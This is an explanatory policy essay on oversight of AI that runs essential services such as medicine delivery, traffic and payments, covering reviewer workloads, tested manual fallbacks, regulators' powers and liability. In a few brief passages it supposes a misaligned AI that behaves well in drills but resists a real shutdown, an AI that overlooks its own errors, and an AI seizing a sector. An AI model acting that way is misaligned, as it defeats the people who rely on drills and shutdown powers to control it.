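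Large systems also make too many decisions for people to check. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 delivery decisions an hour and a reviewer can check one a minute, or 60 an hour. Checking every decision would take about 167 reviewers working at once (10,000 ÷ 60). To cover all 168 hours of the week, the firm would need about 700 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. With that many reviewers to pay, the firm might save little by using the AI.

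If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, each reviewer meets a mistake about every 17 hours, or once in two working days. Bainbridge thought people could not do this kind of watching. Checking a random sample takes fewer reviewers, but four reviewers could check only 240 decisions an hour and would see about one of the ten wrong ones every four hours. They might notice that the AI keeps sending frozen food in unrefrigerated vans, but would miss most of the individual vans.

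Reviewers can do more good by focusing on decisions that would be hard to reverse. If only 1% of the decisions could leave someone without essential medicine, ten reviewers could spend six minutes on each of those. The firm would have to select them by a fixed rule, such as reviewing every cancelled insulin delivery, because an AI that selected them could overlook its own errors. The firm could also add known mistakes to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

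### What a working manual fallback needs

A manual fallback is the staff, skills, equipment and procedures needed to run a system without its automation. It rarely has to replace the whole service. During a long outage, a wholesaler could deliver medicines, baby food and bread, but leave garden furniture in the warehouse. The wholesaler would have to agree on that list beforehand, because customers would all claim priority during the outage.

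The staff would need recent information that did not depend on the AI. Each evening the wholesaler could save its customers' addresses, current orders and stock levels to a separate computer, and print the most urgent ones. The wholesaler would also need phones or radios that work without its usual network, and someone on every shift with the authority to switch the AI off. If pharmacies held five days of insulin, the wholesaler would have five days to get manual deliveries working, but it would have only one if the ordering system had cut those stocks to a day's supply to save money.

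Nobody can know whether the fallback works without using it. The wholesaler could run one district by hand for a day every month and compare the number of deliveries that arrived with the number planned. These tests carry some risk. In November 2026, Workday, which makes software for managing staff, locked out customers after a test of its backup site unexpectedly connected that site to live data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. A firm should start with a small district on a quiet day, as it would with the AI.

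Suppose the wholesaler's AI plans 6,000 deliveries every weekday and a trained person can plan 60. Replacing the AI completely would take 100 planners, but 20 could handle the most important fifth of the deliveries. Keeping 20 full-time planners at $75,000 a year would cost $1.5 million, or about 96 cents per delivery. The wholesaler could instead train 20 of its other employees and pay each $300 a day for two days of practice a month. That would cost $144,000 a year, or about 9 cents per delivery, and would pay for itself if it prevented one $2.9 million loss every 20 years. Equipment and extra stock would add to the cost, and the part-time planners would be slower at first.

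The fallback costs only nine cents, so competition need not force a firm to abandon it in the way that it forced the freight firms to hand over contracts. But the firm has no strong reason to pay for a fallback if patients would bear most of the harm from a shortage. If it waits to set one up until its last experienced planners have retired, it will have to pay people to rediscover how the planners did the work.

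In medicine, practice without AI can also harm patients. Suppose a clinic does 5,000 colonoscopies a year, and AI helps its doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients instead of 25%. If the doctors did a tenth of the examinations without AI to keep up their skills, they would miss adenomas in about 25 more patients a year. The clinic could avoid some of these misses by running the AI during every examination but hiding its findings until the doctor had finished searching each part of the bowel. The doctor would still get the practice, and could go back for anything the AI had detected.

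## Who has the power to limit or stop it?

A wholesaler that would suffer little of the harm from an outage has little reason to pay for a fallback, so someone else may have to require one. Regulators in these four sectors already have strong powers. But they license by function, approving a vehicle, a trading firm or a medical device, and a general system can perform many functions at once.

Suppose one AI agent orders insulin for a chain of pharmacies, sends out the vans and pays the wholesaler. A medicines regulator can recall insulin that got too warm, a transport agency can take unsafe vans off the road, and a bank regulator can make a bank tighten its controls on payments. None of them is responsible for deciding whether one agent should handle the ordering, delivery and payment together. If the tighter controls led the bank to block the agent's payments, the wholesaler might stop delivering,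 and bank regulators do not normally plan for insulin shortages.

### What each regulator can stop

Governments split regulation among separate agencies, even within transport. According to the National Academies, the US Coast Guard can permit autonomous vessels case by case, while the Federal Railroad Administration recently let freight railways test automated track inspection in place of some visual checks. The table lists the main American regulators.

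| Sector | Regulators | What they approve | Can they order a halt? | Does their power reach the AI model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | The national highway safety agency and the states | States permit robotaxi services; carmakers certify their own vehicles | Yes, by recalling vehicles or suspending permits | Only if it also makes the driving system |
| Air, sea and rail | FAA, Coast Guard, Federal Railroad Administration | Aircraft, airlines and vessels; exceptions to rail safety rules | Yes, for unsafe aircraft, ships and trains | Rarely; they deal with manufacturers and operators |
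| Financial markets | SEC, CFTC and bank regulators | Exchanges, brokers and banks | Yes, for trading in a share or a bank's unsafe practices | Partly; bank regulators can examine some companies that serve banks |
| Healthcare | FDA and state licensing boards | Medicines, medical devices and clinicians | Yes, by recalling a device or suspending a licence | Only if it markets the model for medical use |
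| Distribution | No single regulator | Drug wholesalers and lorry operators, among others | Only for unsafe goods, vehicles or workplaces | No |

Regulators do use these powers. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, and China froze new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage. But each halt applies to only one use. If the FDA recalled a diagnostic tool built on a general model, banks and hauliers could keep using the same model. The FDA's authority also depends largely on what a company says its product is for. A company that sells a model as an office assistant generally needs no medical approval, even if doctors ask the model for diagnoses.

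### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the whole problem. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, bans some, and puts the heaviest duties on those it calls high-risk. These include safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. They also include systems for credit scoring, emergency dispatch and the triage of emergency patients. Companies must manage the risks of these systems throughout their use, keep records, and test them for accuracy and security.

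The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The list also leaves out share trading and the distribution of food and medicine, so an agent that rationed insulin among pharmacies might not count as high-risk.

The article on human oversight requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Developers must also make supervisors aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much, which the experiment with radiologists showed is a problem. But the article does not cover whether a city could manage after stopping the AI, and a city could still face gridlock after pressing a working stop button.

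A city that uses a general model for a high-risk task can also take on the legal duties of the system's developer. The original developer must normally supply information to help, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be put to high-risk use. The city might then be responsible for testing a system it doesn't understand.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market, a power that no regulator in the table has. But the Act does not limit how much of a country's transport or medical care may depend on one model.

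Researchers studying AI in transport have paid little attention to these requirements. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that applied AI, mainly language models, to urban transport. In 25 of them the AI made predictions or helped with decisions, but only one study, on fleet dispatching, included even a partial system for managing risk. These were research projects, so companies may do better when they prepare a product for sale.

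### Suppliers that banks cannot do without

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let authorities designate technology companies as critical to finance and supervise them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

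Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes, but cannot order them to shut down a service. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the service. Banks must also have a tested plan for leaving any supplier they rely on for an important function.

Britain has a similar system, under which regulators can give a critical supplier binding directions or bar it from serving financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not named any critical suppliers a year later, when a committee of MPs urged it to act.

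These rules fit the problem well because they apply to a company's position, no matter how intelligent its software is. But the supervisors consider only the risk to finance, so a supplier could lose permission to serve banks and still run hospital rotas.

### The United States at the end of 2026

The US federal government has relied mostly on advice and promises. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, governments and civil society. In December 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and agencies from several other countries issued non-binding guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and railway signals. The guidance warns against letting language models make safety decisions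 and advises operators to keep a way of working without the AI.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the lead federal agency for each critical sector to report every year on the risks of AI in that sector. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined 17 of the resulting assessments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement.

Some states have passed their own AI laws. California requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. A 2025 Montana law is more directly relevant because it requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk-management policy. States can also scale back their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its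 broad AI law in May with one based on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, says the change removed important testing requirements.

In September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, check that their controls work and accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not cover which hospitals or railways depend on the models.

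Federal policy changed quickly that autumn, but few of the changes created binding rules. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In November the task force discussed standards for reporting AI incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

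CISA was not part of the task force, and experts in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and reduced its help to operators. Under its new strategy, CISA promises exercises to help keep essential services running, but it has 180 days to submit a plan for carrying out the strategy, according to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Help Net Security, 2026).

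Most of this effort targets people who use AI to attack infrastructure. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports that in December the government said it was bringing AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators together to strengthen their systems against such attacks. Better encryption would help keep intruders out of a hospital, but it would not help one that had come to depend on an AI it bought.

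Congress is considering stronger powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of an advanced model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

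These powers would reach the developer directly, unlike those of the sector regulators. But the secretary could cause a second disaster by switching off a model that hospitals and food wholesalers depended on. The FRONTIER Act also applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer below that limit could still supply the AI that dispatches most of a country's lorries.

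Neither bill is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. Trump could still veto the rewritten bill. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December.

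### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. American law uses that term for systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021. A new sector must perform common functions for society, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination must help fill it. ARI argues that AI qualifies, partly because other sectors use models built by only a few companies, so a flaw in one model could spread widely.

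Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI a lead federal agency, a defined membership and a formal way to share warnings. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centres, noting that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. But the government would have to choose an agency. ARI prefers CISA, while Commerce and Treasury already have large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). In November, MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* put the number of critical sectors at 16, the same as before ARI's proposal.

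In SC Media, Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-recovery software company Rubrik, supports designation but does not want it to become a "regulatory hammer". He advises organisations to plan for recovery and rehearse failures of their AI models. Rubrik would benefit from more spending on recovery, but his advice is consistent with what happened at Change Healthcare and United Natural Foods.

Designation might be most useful for showing which hospitals, banks and hauliers rely on the same model. But designation alone would not give anyone the power to limit that reliance or order a halt. It might even make a halt less likely, because the lead agency's main job would be to keep AI running.

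### Who pays when a delegated decision does harm?

An AI cannot pay damages, so courts look for a responsible person or company, usually starting with whoever used the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

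Making the developer pay is harder. Suppose a wholesaler rents an agent for $100,000 a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The agent cancels a delivery of insulin, and a court orders the wholesaler to pay the injured patients $5 million. The wholesaler can recover at most $100,000 from the developer and must pay the other $4.9 million itself. This gives it a strong reason to supervise the agent. The developer knows far more about the agent's weaknesses but has much less reason to fix them. The patients might sue the developer directly, but they would have to show that its model caused the cancellation.

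New EU rules make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that its maker was careless. A court can also presume that the product was defective if the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove. The rules protect individuals who suffer injury or property damage, but not investors who lose money because an agent traded badly.

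In the United States, two bills described by the law firm Crowell & Moring would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. Voluntary commitments may also matter in court. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that commitments such as the White House accord can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. A developer without outside audits might one day have to explain in court why it has none.

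In Britain, a self-driving car's insurer pays the victim of a crash first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for medicine deliveries would spare patients from working out which of several companies caused a mistake.

Liability works less well for very large failures and for gradual ones. A national payment outage could cost more than the developer is worth, so the threat of being sued for the full amount would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy. If a city slowly loses the ability to run its own traffic signals, there may be no injured person who can sue until something goes wrong.

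### Require a fallback and test it

Regulators could require every operator of an essential service to show twice a year that it can provide a minimum service without its AI. This would help prevent operators from becoming dependent on the AI they delegate to. It would also make other powers easier to use, since a minister who knows that hospitals can manage for a week without AI will be more willing to order a shutdown. American hospitals already have to practise for emergencies, so regulators could add the loss of an AI to those exercises.

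In the earlier example, a fallback cost the wholesaler about nine cents per delivery, plus equipment and extra stock. If every wholesaler had to keep a fallback, none could win customers by going without one. Inspectors would need to choose some of the drill dates themselves, or firms would practise only on their quietest days. Drills would not reveal an AI that ran the service smoothly but gave medicine to the wrong patients. A misaligned AI might also cooperate in every drill and then resist a real shutdown.

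### Limit reliance on one supplier

A government could also cap the share of an essential service that runs on one company's AI. American law already sets a similar limit in banking, where it generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits.

Suppose one AI plans all of a country's medicine deliveries and fails on 0.1% of days, or about once every 1,000 days. If four equally reliable suppliers each planned a quarter of the deliveries and failed independently, some deliveries would stop about once every 250 days, but they would almost never all stop together. The average number of missed deliveries would be the same unless the other three suppliers could take over the failed one's work, which would require each to have a third more capacity.

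A cap would also weaken a supplier's power to raise prices and make it harder for one company's AI to seize a whole sector. Cordell Schachter, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Transportation, warns in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Hurry up and Wait to Deploy Generative AI in Transportation* that an operator relying on a single AI company could lose its service if that company failed. But a cap would force some buyers to use a worse model, and many would pay to connect their systems to more than one. It would also protect less if the suppliers rented the same data centres or their models made the same mistakes. Regulators could begin by requiring operators to prove they can switch suppliers within a set time, which would cost less than a cap.

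### Approve general systems before they run essential services

Schachter would keep generative AI out of transport operations until laws require adequate safeguards, but would let staff try it in office work. A less sweeping rule would require approval before a general system ran any essential service. Such a rule could stop a dangerous system before anyone depended on it, whereas recalls and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

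Deciding what evidence is enough would be hard. Even for one well-defined task, a company would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below one in 1,000. An update to the model could make the old results unreliable. If the developer updated it every two months and each approval took six months, a hospital would always be about three versions behind. The FDA has reduced this problem for medical devices by letting makers get some planned changes approved in advance.

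Approving a particular role would be more practical than approving a whole model. A regulator might allow an agent to order insulin for 50 pharmacies, with a spending limit and no power to change its own permissions, and then consider expanding to 500 pharmacies after a year. An agency would still have to check whether the same model has been approved separately to run vans, payments and hospital beds, which no sector regulator is now responsible for doing.

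### Put the systems under public control

Public ownership could remove some bad incentives. A government that reviewed Medicare claims with its own AI would not have to pay a company a share of the savings from refused claims, although it might still refuse treatment if it were under pressure to cut spending. Voters could also demand to know how the system allocated scarce medicine.

A public hospital that rents a private company's model still depends on that company. To avoid this, a government would have to develop its own model or run one that anyone can download. Either way, it would have to pay for the computers and specialists. Publicly run systems can also fail, as the FAA's outage in November showed.

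The greatest danger of public control is that the government would gain too much power. A president who already commanded the army could also control food, payments and medical care, which would make it easier to stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A more limited form of public control would let the government take over a service only when its operator fails. Britain has long kept a public company ready to run trains when this happens. A city's contract for an AI-run service could similarly give it rights to the data, passwords and software required to take over, but the city would also need people who could run the service.

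### What would delay cost?

All these rules could slow the spread of systems that save lives. Close to 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently. If robotaxis could do a tenth of the driving with half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, a rule that delayed this by a year would lead to about 2,000 more deaths (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.5). The halving is only an assumption, but Waymo's record on injuries makes some reduction likely. These deaths are also easy to overlook, because nobody knows which people a robotaxi would have saved.

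Most of the benefits researchers have measured so far do not require a general system to be in charge. Waymo's cars are narrow systems, and Penda's clinicians still made the final decisions. Regulators could let both uses expand under ordinary safety rules and require special approval only for general systems whose failure could stop an essential service. While introducing the AI, operators could train people to take over if it failed, so the training need not delay its use. A serious failure can also cause delay, as Baidu's did in Wuhan.

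This reply is weaker for a rural hospital that has no doctor at night, where patients could die while a regulator waited for evidence from 3,000 cases. The regulator could give such a hospital temporary permission to use the AI, on condition that it published its results and kept a doctor available by telephone. The regulator could also publish its estimates of the deaths caused by waiting and the deaths the AI might cause side by side. Both estimates would be uncertain, but officials would then have to defend a delay as carefully as an approval.
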